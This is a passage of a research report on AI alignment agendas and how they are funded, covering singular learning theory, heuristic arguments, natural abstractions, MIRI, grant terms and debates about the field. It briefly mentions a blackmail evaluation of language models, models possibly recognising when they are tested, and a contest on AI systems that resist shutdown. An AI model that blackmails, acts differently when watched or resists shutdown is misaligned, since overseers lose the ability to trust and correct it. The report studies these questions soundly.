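### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory began as pure mathematics. Around 2000, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe started using algebraic geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Standard statistics handles these models badly because it measures a model's complexity by counting parameters.

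Watanabe's central formula compares possible solutions by a quantity called free energy, where lower is better. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

n·L + λ·log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error on each one, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

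The formula predicts sudden changes. Suppose one solution has an average error 0.01 higher than another but a λ 20 lower. With little data, the simpler solution has the lower free energy. Once n passes about 20,000, its extra error outweighs its saving in complexity, and the more accurate solution has the lower free energy. If a dangerous ability appeared through a change like this, changes in λ might help researchers notice it.

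The mathematician Daniel Murfet and others began applying the theory to alignment, and Timaeus got its first funding in August 2023. That October, Chen, Lau, Murfet and colleagues published *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied one of the tiny networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* and found that training moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, much as the theory suggested. Within a year of that first grant, Hoogland and colleagues had used estimates of λ to find distinct stages in the training of small language models.

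By the three-year mark, in August 2026, the agenda had produced more results. Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus, describes it as one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory to practical applications in models with about a billion parameters. Resolution also says the theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

The main doubt is whether the formula applies to how networks are actually trained. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by making many small adjustments. Agreement in small networks is useful evidence, but a developer would need to know that the theory still works in the systems that matter.

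### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, works on rare failures that testing often doesn't find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. A mathematical proof could rule out the behaviour, but nobody expects to write proofs about everything a large network does.

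*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (November 2022), proposed using heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument treats events as unrelated until someone gives a reason to connect them. If a catastrophe requires three internal conditions, each true for one input in a thousand, the first estimate of its probability is one in a billion. If someone then shows that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. Such an argument can turn out to be wrong, but researchers can use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before one appears in a test.

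After a year, a reviewer would have had a clear statement of the problem and a list of properties a good method should have, but no general method. The first substantial experiment came in October 2024, when Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce very unlikely words (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Two families of methods beat random testing. The better one searched for inputs that would trigger the rare output. The other, which is closer to the original idea, estimated the probability from patterns in the model's internal activity.

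By late 2025 the agenda also had a precise conjecture about random circuits. Roughly, if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit, then there is a short explanation of that property that a computer can check. Mathematicians with no interest in alignment can work on this, and Resolution expects that methods from other areas of complexity theory may settle some of the agenda's conjectures. The work does not yet give developers a reliable estimate of how often a large model will do something terrible.

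### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads different minds to tend to learn the same concepts. For example, people and AI systems would both learn something like "tree". If this were true, researchers might be able to find the concepts people care about inside an AI system. The hypothesis is close to the third claim in *Zoom In*, that similar features appear in different networks.

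In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for John Wentworth's work on tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score. By August, Wentworth had a theorem that when information passes through a long chain of steps, each step eventually either preserves it perfectly or loses it. Only certain summaries of a distant system can therefore reach an observer, and Wentworth proposes that concepts consist of these summaries.

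A reviewer in April 2022 would have had this theorem and related posts, but no general tool for measuring abstractions. By April 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell had a better definition, which they called a "natural latent". A coin's bias is a simple example because it meets both requirements of the definition: once you know the bias, one flip tells you nothing more about the others, and you can estimate the bias from any large group of flips. If two observers make the same predictions and their concepts meet both requirements, then under certain conditions those concepts must be equivalent.

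Real concepts will only roughly meet the requirements for natural latents, so the theorems have to allow for small errors. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof about such errors. About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed it was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell soon had a new proof, using a different measure of error. Checking the mathematics took weeks, but it will take much longer to find out whether the concepts inside large AI systems are natural latents.

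### Agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out its agent foundations agenda in December 2014. Its researchers wanted to understand how an ideal agent should reason about itself, other agents and mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out.

The first results came quickly. In August 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano published a paper on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let ideal agents reason about others as powerful as themselves without contradiction. At the end of that year, a reviewer could have asked a mathematician to check the paper.

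The agenda's best-known result, *Logical Induction* by Garrabrant and colleagues, came in September 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real reasoner doesn't know the trillionth digit of pi, and might sensibly give each possible value a 10% chance until it has done the calculation. *Logical Induction* describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements in general. It imagines a market where traders bet on these statements and the prices are the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner does well if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that meeting it brings many other good properties, such as learning patterns in mathematics before being able to prove them.

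The algorithm is far too slow to use, but the theorem impressed people outside MIRI. Open Philanthropy increased its support the next year, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed the work very favourably. After three years, MIRI had the most impressive theorem of any agenda in this history.

It was also the agenda that its sponsor, MIRI, later gave up. From 2018 MIRI kept much of its newer research private, so outsiders couldn't review it, and in 2020 it said that progress on that work had been disappointing. In 2024 it moved its main effort to policy and public communication and parted ways with its agent foundations team. It did so because its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, not because it had found an error in logical induction. Other researchers, including Altair, still work on agent foundations.

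### The dates side by side

| Agenda | Start | First checkable result | Main setback or correction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail evaluation | Early 2025 | Mid-2025: scores for 16 models | Models may recognise the test | Others can rerun it, but its value for predicting real use is unclear |
| Circuits in neural networks | March 2020 | March 2020: curve detectors | 2025 and 2026: autoencoders disappoint, and neurons look clearer than expected | Researchers disagree about what to study |
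| Debate | May 2018 | May 2018: digit experiment | December 2020: obfuscated arguments | Partial solutions in theory, mixed experiments |
| Singular learning theory | About 2000, or 2023 for Timaeus | October 2023: sudden changes in a tiny network | None as clear as the others | Applications in models with about a billion parameters |
| Heuristic arguments | November 2022 | October 2024: estimates of rare outputs | October 2024: a rival method does better | Precise conjectures, no method for large models |
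| Natural abstractions | April 2021 | August 2021: theorem about distant information | October 2025: error in a published proof | Repaired theorem, few direct tests on AI systems |
| MIRI's agent foundations | December 2014 | August 2015: reflective oracles | 2024: MIRI ends the programme | Others continue the work |

Six of the seven agendas had a checkable result within a year, if singular learning theory is timed from Timaeus's first grant. The waiting-time model left out correct results from unsound agendas, and including them makes an early result much weaker evidence that an agenda is sound. Suppose 80% of sound theory agendas and 60% of unsound ones have some checkable result after a year. A funder who initially gave an agenda a 30% chance of being sound should then raise that to only 36% if it has a result by then, and lower it to 18% if it has none.

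The table probably makes alignment research look faster than it is, because it includes only agendas that lasted long enough to become known. Someone who spent a year on a theory, found nothing and lost funding is unlikely to have left a dated record. Early results also help an agenda attract money and recruits, so agendas without them are the most likely to be missing. These omissions also make the table unsuitable for estimating what share of agendas succeed.

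The start dates are debatable too. Singular learning theory took over twenty years to reach alignment if it began with Watanabe, but only two months to produce a result if the count starts with Timaeus. The circuits agenda could also start much earlier than 2020. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces doubts about individual neurons back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found them no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. MIRI's researchers were proving theorems before they wrote their agenda. Grant applicants can choose whichever date makes their agenda look best, so a reviewer should ask what people already knew when the money arrived.

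Employers supported much of the long-running work in these histories. Irving worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, Murfet had a tenured university post before he joined Timaeus, and Watanabe was also an academic. None of them needed a funder to renew a one-year grant when a theorem took longer than expected. This is consistent with Myers and Tham's survey, which found that a long horizon is worth more to someone with a secure job.

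### Early signs of progress and how they mislead

A precisely stated conjecture is one of the first signs of progress a theorist can offer. It shows that a vague idea has become definite enough to be false, and it lets people outside the project work on it. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, so stating a conjecture precisely can be real progress. But a researcher can also choose a conjecture because it looks provable. The conjecture about random circuits might be true without making trained networks, which are far from random, any easier to explain.

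Counterexamples are easier to trust because one is enough to refute a general statement, but it may not refute the whole agenda. Wentworth and Lorell repaired their proof by changing how they measured error, and debate theorists found a partial answer to obfuscated arguments after more than four years. Funders who stop at the first counterexample will lose agendas like these, but if they accept every repair, they may never stop funding an agenda. It helps to check whether the new version still covers the cases that made the old one worth funding.

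People can also misread a counterexample. The cat-and-car neuron seemed to show that neurons were the wrong thing to study, and much of the field moved to other methods. If Cammarata is right, the neuron mostly showed that one old network was poorly designed.

A prediction that comes true in a small model is more persuasive, since it could have failed, but another theory may predict the same result. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, and the tiny networks had them. Finding such neurons isn't enough to show that a network is using superposition, though, because they can also form without it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the example of a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one input, the model predicts that word correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly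 among the other three, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for two inputs, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs.

Small models may also differ from large ones in ways that matter to a result. *Toy Models of Superposition* warned that its findings about how the tiny networks learned were among the least certain to hold in real ones. The first alignment result from singular learning theory came from studying how one of those tiny networks learned. The later work on language models is therefore much more important than a second success with a tiny network would have been, though the first result isn't necessarily wrong.

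Comparison with a strong, simple alternative is the hardest of these tests to pass by accident. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that researchers on a sparse autoencoder project repeatedly got an exciting result, worked hard to find a good alternative method, and then saw the sparse autoencoders' advantage disappear. The early measurements were correct and would have looked good in a grant renewal application.

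This test suits interpretability better than agent foundations, because the theorist's definition of agency doesn't compete with anything on a practical task. He could still compare it with simpler definitions on a list of agreed test cases, like the one suggested for a staged grant. Another mathematician could check whether it sorts the thermostat, the chess program and the other cases better than a one-line rule such as "anything that acts differently when its surroundings change". He might tailor his definition to the list, so the funder should withhold a few cases until the review.

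## What grant lengths alignment funders offer

Evidence that changed people's minds about an alignment agenda often took two to six years to arrive. Funders' public calls for alignment projects mostly offer six months to two years of funding. Some grants last three years, but the longer term seems to depend more on the recipient than on how slow the research is.

### The Alignment Project's first round

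The AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project opened its first round in July 2025, with £15 million for projects of £50,000 to £1 million each. Several governments, companies and charities contributed. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends, but does not require, that projects last 6 to 24 months in general, and 4 to 6 months if AISI funds them directly.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, though it would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. Reporting varies by project but typically includes a monthly call with a research sponsor, an AISI expert assigned to the project. At the end, the grantee submits a final report, and AISI checks whether the project met all the agreed outcomes.

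AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate impact and longer-term effects, but its recommended project lengths suit evaluation work much better than theory. In the waiting-time model, a sound evaluation agenda has a 49% to 63% chance of producing a checkable result within four to six months, and a 98% chance within 24 months. A sound theory agenda has an 8% to 12% chance within four to six months, and a 39% chance within 24 months. If no theory agenda can produce anything checkable in its first two years, even the longest recommended project ends just as a first result becomes possible.

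### A theorist's application

Suppose the theorist, who has no university job, applies for two years of funding to work on his definition of agency. AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. It welcomed independent researchers but would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the money. A postdoc with one year left on a contract would need an extension to lead a two-year project, although the grant could pay the salary. The agreement would end if an applicant moved to another university partway through. Under these rules, a secure job makes a long grant easier to hold as well as more valuable.

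PhD students could work on a project but could lead one only if their university employed them. AISI would not pay for a full four-year PhD, and even the longest recommended grant would cover only half of one. AISI invited people who were new to alignment but excluded training costs, so a mathematician who needed six months to learn the field would probably have to fund that time another way.

The first application form allows 500 words for the problem and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a successful proposal must be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and must come from a team that is likely to deliver it.

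Two of the criteria, feasibility and actionability, are harder for the theorist to meet than for the evaluator. A feasible project needs goals that it can realistically reach on time, and an actionable one needs "clear, tangible outputs" and a plan for getting people to use them. The evaluator can promise two hundred programming jobs by month four and scores by month eight. If the theorist promises a theorem within two years, then under the model he has at most a 39% chance of proving it in time, even if his agenda is sound.

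He can avoid this by promising a paper, which AISI accepts as a deliverable. His timeline might look like this:

- Month 3: a list of test cases, including the thermostat and the chess program.
- Month 9: a comparison of existing definitions on those cases.
- Month 18: a new definition, with the cases where it fails.
- Month 24: a paper containing any theorems or counterexamples.

A competent theorist could probably meet all four milestones, but only the last two would give AISI much evidence about whether his definition is good.

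The timeline becomes a problem if he wants to abandon the comparison. Suppose he realises in month five that all the existing definitions fail for the same reason, which makes comparing them pointless. He could explain this on the next monthly call, and a good sponsor would tell him to drop it. But AISI ties its payments to milestones. If a grantee can't complete a project, AISI holds a formal review, after which the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back unless the grantee has valid reasons. A cautious theorist might therefore spend four more months on the comparison.

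The monthly calls could also help him, because they put his sponsor in a good position to judge his unfinished work. However, AISI kept sponsors off the panel that made the final assessment of applications, to avoid bias towards projects they had helped with. If it used the same rule for a second application, a sponsor who had followed his work for two years could help him write it but couldn't vote on it.

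AISI was more flexible about start dates. It expected work to begin about two weeks after both sides signed the agreement, and a participant in its webinar pointed out that hiring would then use up much of a short grant. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their timelines, and it was willing to consider later starts. A later start allows time for hiring, but not for the theorist's slow start afterwards.

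### The awards and the missing second round

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026, by which time new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million. Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, including about 60% of those shortlisted. The average award was about £450,000.

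Theorists could clearly win grants, since two of the three funded projects that AISI described start from theory. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the mathematics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Bergemann also developed the model with Hege, discussed earlier, of when to stop funding a project. In the other, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make its results easier to predict. They already have the theory and will use the grant to test it at a larger scale. In the third project, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system meant to be safe by design.

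AISI chose these three projects to show the range of its awards, so they aren't evidence of how much of the money went to theory. The professors leading the two theoretical projects are also well established and don't need the grant to keep their jobs. The announcement doesn't give the length of any project.

In the same announcement, AISI said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and *Our priority research areas* also gave summer 2026 as the expected date. AISI now says on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round terms to compare with those of the first round.

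This matters most to people with short projects. A grantee who started in December 2025 with twelve months of funding might have planned to apply again in the summer. The first round took at most ten weeks from the application deadline to the planned decision, so the timing would have worked well. Without a second round, this person can ask AISI for more funding, which it does not guarantee, or look for another funder. Someone who started a 24-month grant at the same time has until December 2027 for a suitable call to open. A model of renewal that includes only decision time leaves out this risk, because a funder that decides quickly may still have no call open when the money runs out.

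### Other public calls

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the UK research agency ARIA in a call for work on the risks of many interacting AI agents. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million. Projects in both tiers last one to two years, so a larger grant can pay for more people or computing power but not a longer project.

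According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers in that call also consider whether applicants can achieve their milestones and deliverables in the stated time. This is reasonable to ask of any project, but as with the Alignment Project, it rewards theorists for promising a paper on existing definitions over a theorem they may never prove.

Open Philanthropy, before it became Coefficient Giving, expected single projects in its 2025 technical call to last from six months to two years, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. The call also offered start-up money for new academic labs, general support for existing research organisations and funding for new ones, but gave no length for these. A later Coefficient Giving call, for projects that could improve high-stakes decisions, had the same typical range for proposals received by February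 2026.

In global health, Coefficient Giving does allow more time for larger grants. In a 2026 call for new funds in that field, it offers $200,000 to $10 million over up to 24 months, or $10 million and above over up to 36 months.

Doctoral students can get longer support. The Vitalik Buterin fellowships fund PhD students in AI safety for several years. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants for its 2026 PhD fellowship, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All 14 get annual budgets for things like conferences and computing. Only the "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants (two or three people), also get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses, for up to three years.

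The table below lists these terms. It also covers the short grants that independent researchers often get, the 2026 grant to Resolution, and AISI's Challenge Fund, a 2025 programme of grants worth £50,000 to £200,000 described in AISI's *Grants*. A dash means the call or announcement does not include the term.

| Funder and programme | Year | Type of work | Length | Payment | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
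| AISI, Alignment Project, general | 2025 | Alignment theory or experiments | 6–24 months recommended | Monthly in arrears, against milestones | Usually monthly calls, then a final report |
| AISI, Alignment Project, funded directly | 2025 | Alignment theory or experiments | 4–6 months recommended | Monthly in arrears, against milestones | Usually monthly calls, then a final report |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | 2025 | AI safety and security | — | Monthly in arrears, against milestones | Progress updates and regular meetings |
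| Open Philanthropy, single projects | 2025 | Technical AI safety | Usually 6 months to 2 years | After legal checks | — |
| Open Philanthropy, organisations | 2025 | General support or a new institute | — | After legal checks | — |
| Coefficient Giving, decision-making call | To February 2026 | Tools for high-stakes decisions | Usually 6 months to 2 years | — | — |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | 2026 | Risks from interacting AI agents | 1–2 years | — | — |
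| Cooperative AI Foundation, PhD Scholars | 2026 | Doctoral research | Up to 3 years | Up to $40,000 a year | — |
| Long-Term Future Fund and similar funders | 2021 onwards | Independent research by individuals | Often 6–12 months | — | — |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | 2026 | Alignment theory and rigorous experiments | Not published | $108m base, $52m conditional | — |

### The Resolution grant

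Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, the theory-focused nonprofit that absorbed Timaeus, is much larger than anything in the open calls. Resolution describes it as a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its whole technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's fellowship page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

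This is a staged grant, but the published conditions don't include a research result. Resolution could go two years without an important theorem and still qualify for the $52 million if it hired well and had a use for the computing power. This keeps slow research from being judged too early. But meeting the conditions won't show Coefficient Giving whether the research is working, since there is no obvious reason why a group with an unsound agenda would find it harder to hire.

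Resolution hasn't published how long its funding is meant to last. The base would last four years at $27 million a year and two years at $54 million. Resolution plans to grow quickly, pay well above the usual salaries at nonprofits and universities, and buy a lot of computing power to help automate its research. The better its hiring goes, the sooner it will need the conditional money or a new funder.

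Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to attract others once it can show that partly automated theory and experiments succeed, so its results will eventually be tested, though nobody has announced a date. In the meantime, its theorists don't have to write renewal applications every year. Resolution still has to secure funding for the whole organisation, but it can protect its employees from many smaller funding problems, much as a university does.

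The base includes a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere. Resolution could help some researchers whose work is slow by offering them the kind of funding horizon its own staff have.

### Does length depend on the agenda or the recipient?

If funders matched grant length to feedback time, theorists would get longer grants than evaluators. A few of Coefficient Giving's past awards, most made when it was called Open Philanthropy, allow a rough check.

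Two university grants from May 2025 both last three years, although one funds theoretical research and the other pays for computing power. The first gives the University of Texas at Austin $1.65 million for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* gives the date. The second, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, gives Jacob Steinhardt's lab about $2.6 million.

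Other technical grants to universities were shorter. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a two-year grant of $412,500 for work on making AI agents safer. Open Philanthropy also recommended $596,200 over two years for a Yale project that evaluates how persuasive language models are.

Policy organisations also got two-year grants. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for general support. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records a two-year grant of $11.5 million, nearly 28 times the size of the Waterloo grant. Closer to the theorist's own subject, AI Alignment Awards got $75,000 over 18 months, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest*. The contest asked for ideas on designing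 AI systems that don't resist being switched off.

Grants to individuals varied most. Open Philanthropy paid one person $19,200 to study machine learning for four months and another person $163,830 for two years of projects on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.

The table shows the lengths of these grants, together with Epoch AI's three-year renewal.

| Recipient | Theory and concepts | Other technical research | Policy, study and other work |
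|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3 years | 2, 2 and 3 years | — |
| Organisations | 18 months | — | 2, 2 and 3 years |
| Individuals | — | — | 4 months and 2 years |

Grant length seems to depend more on the recipient than on the research agenda. Every university grant here lasts at least two years, whether it pays for theory, an evaluation or computers. The shortest grant went to an individual, and the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Adam Shimi, also an individual, lasted a year. Universities hire doctoral students and postdocs for years at a time, which might explain why their grants are longer. But the table has only ten grants, just two of them in the theory column, and the individuals were doing different kinds of work from the professors.

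Open Philanthropy's short summaries of some other grants give the amount but not the length. These include $400,000 for a test of AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and $547,452 for another benchmark at Carnegie Mellon University. If staff tend to mention the length only when a grant lasts several years, many of the grants with no stated length could be for a year or less, and evaluation grants might be shorter on average than theory grants after all.

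A larger sample would be easy to collect if funders published grant lengths. Open Philanthropy's public table listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not its duration. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it lacks any lengths that funders haven't released. Longterm Wiki has copied the descriptions of more than 2,600 Coefficient Giving grants, including some outside AI. Someone could search these for phrases like "over two years", but would miss grants whose descriptions don't state a length. Coefficient Giving could publish the lengths of its own grants by adding a duration column to its table.

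In the waiting-time model, extending a grant from two years to three raises a sound but slow theory agenda's chance of producing a checkable result from 39% to 53%. If nothing checkable can appear in the first two years, the chance rises from zero to 39%. Aaronson's grant is long enough to give even an agenda with that delay a reasonable chance.

### What researchers can expect beyond the stated term

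Researchers can be funded for much longer than the stated length of a grant. Steinhardt's current three-year grant, which ends in about May 2028, followed earlier support in March 2022. If there was no gap, his lab will have had more than six years of funding by the time the current grant ends. The published terms don't show whether his grantmakers told him early on that they expected to continue or whether he had to make the case again from the beginning. With that kind of reassurance, the head of a lab might start a five-year project on a three-year grant that would otherwise look reckless.

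The length on offer also doesn't show who has a realistic chance of getting it. In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy marked some topics as favourites and warned that others would face a high bar. The high-bar topics included conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, which are probably the closest matches for the theorist's search for a definition of agency. His project would also have needed insights that could plausibly apply to language models. But the funder was not simply avoiding theory, since its favourites included estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour, the problem that heuristic arguments are meant to solve.

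Some renewals may depend on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that several major safety funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One commenter shared an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Another comment was that safety funding might matter much less if AI had stalled.

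If the 10% estimate is right and such a crash would stop most renewals, a researcher with a two-year grant has about a one-in-ten chance of losing support when it ends, however good the work is. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe this financing risk, which depends as much on when the money is paid as on the length of the grant. A theorist who receives four years of money at the start can keep working through a crash, but a funder that promised four annual payments may be unable to make the later ones.

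## The dispute over whether funding pushes alignment towards fast-feedback work

Published grant terms show how long funders will pay for research, but not whether those terms change what people study. John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks the alignment field rewards work on easy problems over work on important ones. Some of his critics think researchers are right to prefer problems they can make progress on, and that theorists have too often worked for years on the wrong thing.

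### How much of the field is theory?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations that do technical safety research, with an estimated 604 full-time equivalent staff, and gives each organisation one label. Three groups labelled "agent foundations" have eight people between them, and the Alignment Research Center, labelled "theoretical AI safety research", has four. These 12 theorists make up 2% of the total. Interpretability has 122 people and evaluations have 100.

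Some theorists are counted under other labels. The list classes Timaeus as interpretability, for example, and everyone at AISI as evaluations. Adding Timaeus and two groups labelled "interdisciplinary" would raise theory to 30 people, or 5%. The list also leaves out nearly everyone who works alone on a grant, and its staff numbers are estimates from websites and publications. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten people, but a researcher there thought the true number was about 18.

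Arb Research's 2025 review sorts work by agenda instead of by employer. Its *Theory* page lists 65 papers and posts under nine agendas, compared with 183 for evaluations. According to its *Methodology* page, an agenda can be a set of papers with similar methods or aims, or a group of people who work together. The same work can appear under several agendas. The reviewers also moved agendas with no public output that year out of the main list, and a theorist who spent 2025 rejecting definitions without posting any of them would not have appeared.

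The table compares these counts with a count of safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. A language model categorized the conference papers using their titles and abstracts.

| What is counted | Theory | Total | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at safety organisations, 2025 | 12 | 604 | 2% |
| Papers and posts in Arb Research's review, 2025 | 65 | about 800 | 8% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019 to mid-2026 | 27 | 2,328 | 1% |

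The conference figure covers only agent foundations and leaves out blog posts, where a lot of theory appears. Arb Research's reviewers searched the Alignment Forum, a website that carries many such posts, so it is unsurprising that they found a higher share of theory. Even so, Arb estimates that the eight theory agendas other than agent foundations have between 14 and 73 full-time people in total. It estimates that more than 500 people do the everyday work of adjusting models' behaviour, most of them at AI companies.

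It is harder to say how theory's share has changed. Going by the founding and closing dates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, theory had 12 of the field's 154 people in 2020, ten of them at MIRI. By 2025 those ten had gone and newer groups had added ten, so theory still had 12 people, while the field's total had grown to 604. The 2020 total is probably too high, though, because the method assumes that every organisation has always been as large as it is now.

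*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants, appears to show a much steeper decline. Foundations and strategy make up 67% of its events from 2005 to 2013, but 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. However, the first period has just nine events, and the category also includes forecasting and philosophical work on global risks.

The same dataset has 79 grants worth $764 million. Field-building, which includes fellowships and large government programmes, received $326 million. Evaluations received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from governments. Interpretability received only about $1 million, but AI companies and investors also pay for this work, so grants reveal little about its total funding. Agent foundations received more grant money per preprint than the average agenda, which would be surprising if funders were underfunding theory. However, work that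 theorists publish on forums isn't counted as preprints, which inflates the ratio.

The dataset has no grants from 2026, so it leaves out the $108 million base of Resolution's grant. That award equals about a seventh of all the grant money in the dataset and could make every count above out of date.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's late 2024 postmortem on the field starts from the claim that most alignment researchers are like the drunk in the old joke, who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is. He doesn't defend this claim in the post, which is about how the field got that way, and he asks readers who dispute the claim to argue elsewhere.

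He begins with a selection effect, using the example of two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its cameras or other sensors could mislead people. Bob chooses debate. Alice learns why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer. After enough people have gone through this, most of the field is working on easy problems.

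Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. The selection argument therefore explains why a field might move towards easy work, but does not establish whether it has moved too far.

He adds a story about an AI company whose chief executive wants to build powerful AI first and also needs a safety strategy. Of two prominent experts, one says alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's view leaves a little room for racing. The company officially adopts the second view, but the version that spreads among its staff is quite different and even friendlier to racing.

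His third explanation is psychological. Carol, another newcomer, wonders how anyone could solve Alice's problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she goes back to something easier, and she later finds a respectable reason for the switch. Wentworth thinks people with more technical knowledge would see somewhere to start. He therefore mostly blames recruitment, which he says relied too heavily on ordinary science and engineering students from effective altruism clubs.

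Only the selection story is directly about funding, and grant length plays a small part in it. Wentworth mentions that Alice might lose her funding for lack of results, but in his main version she leaves because she is stuck. A three-year grant would help her if she needed more time, but probably not if she lacked the mathematics. In the waiting-time model, four months without a result should lower her belief in a slow agenda only from 30% to 28%, so she would need another reason to give up that soon.

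The stories about companies and recruitment concern prestige and hiring, and so do Wentworth's remedies, which don't include longer grants. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and give them a community, mostly separate from the existing field, where progress on the central problems would earn attention.

His account of recruitment does not fit MATS well, a large programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, replied that undergraduates were only about 20% of participants in the last four or so rounds, and that student groups came sixth among sources of applicants. About half of those accepted were working professionals. Another commenter pointed out that dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment. If most of the field still works on easier problems, recruiting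 more people with this training may not change that.

Wentworth also narrowed his claim in the comments. He doesn't count interpretability as part of the problem, and says it might plausibly be on track to handle the core of alignment if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is the largest specific category in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with a fifth of the staff, and many of its experiments give feedback within hours. So even Wentworth doesn't treat fast feedback as a sign that work is unimportant.

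The best evidence about grants came from his readers. One researcher wrote that almost all junior researchers have reasons to chase papers for longer than they should, and that they would have stopped sooner themselves without short grants that required visible progress. Another had tried the hard problems several times, alone and unfunded, and burned out each time. Both were reporting their own choices, in a thread that probably attracted people with such complaints, but the first account describes the effect in dispute.

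### Paying for work that nobody can specify yet

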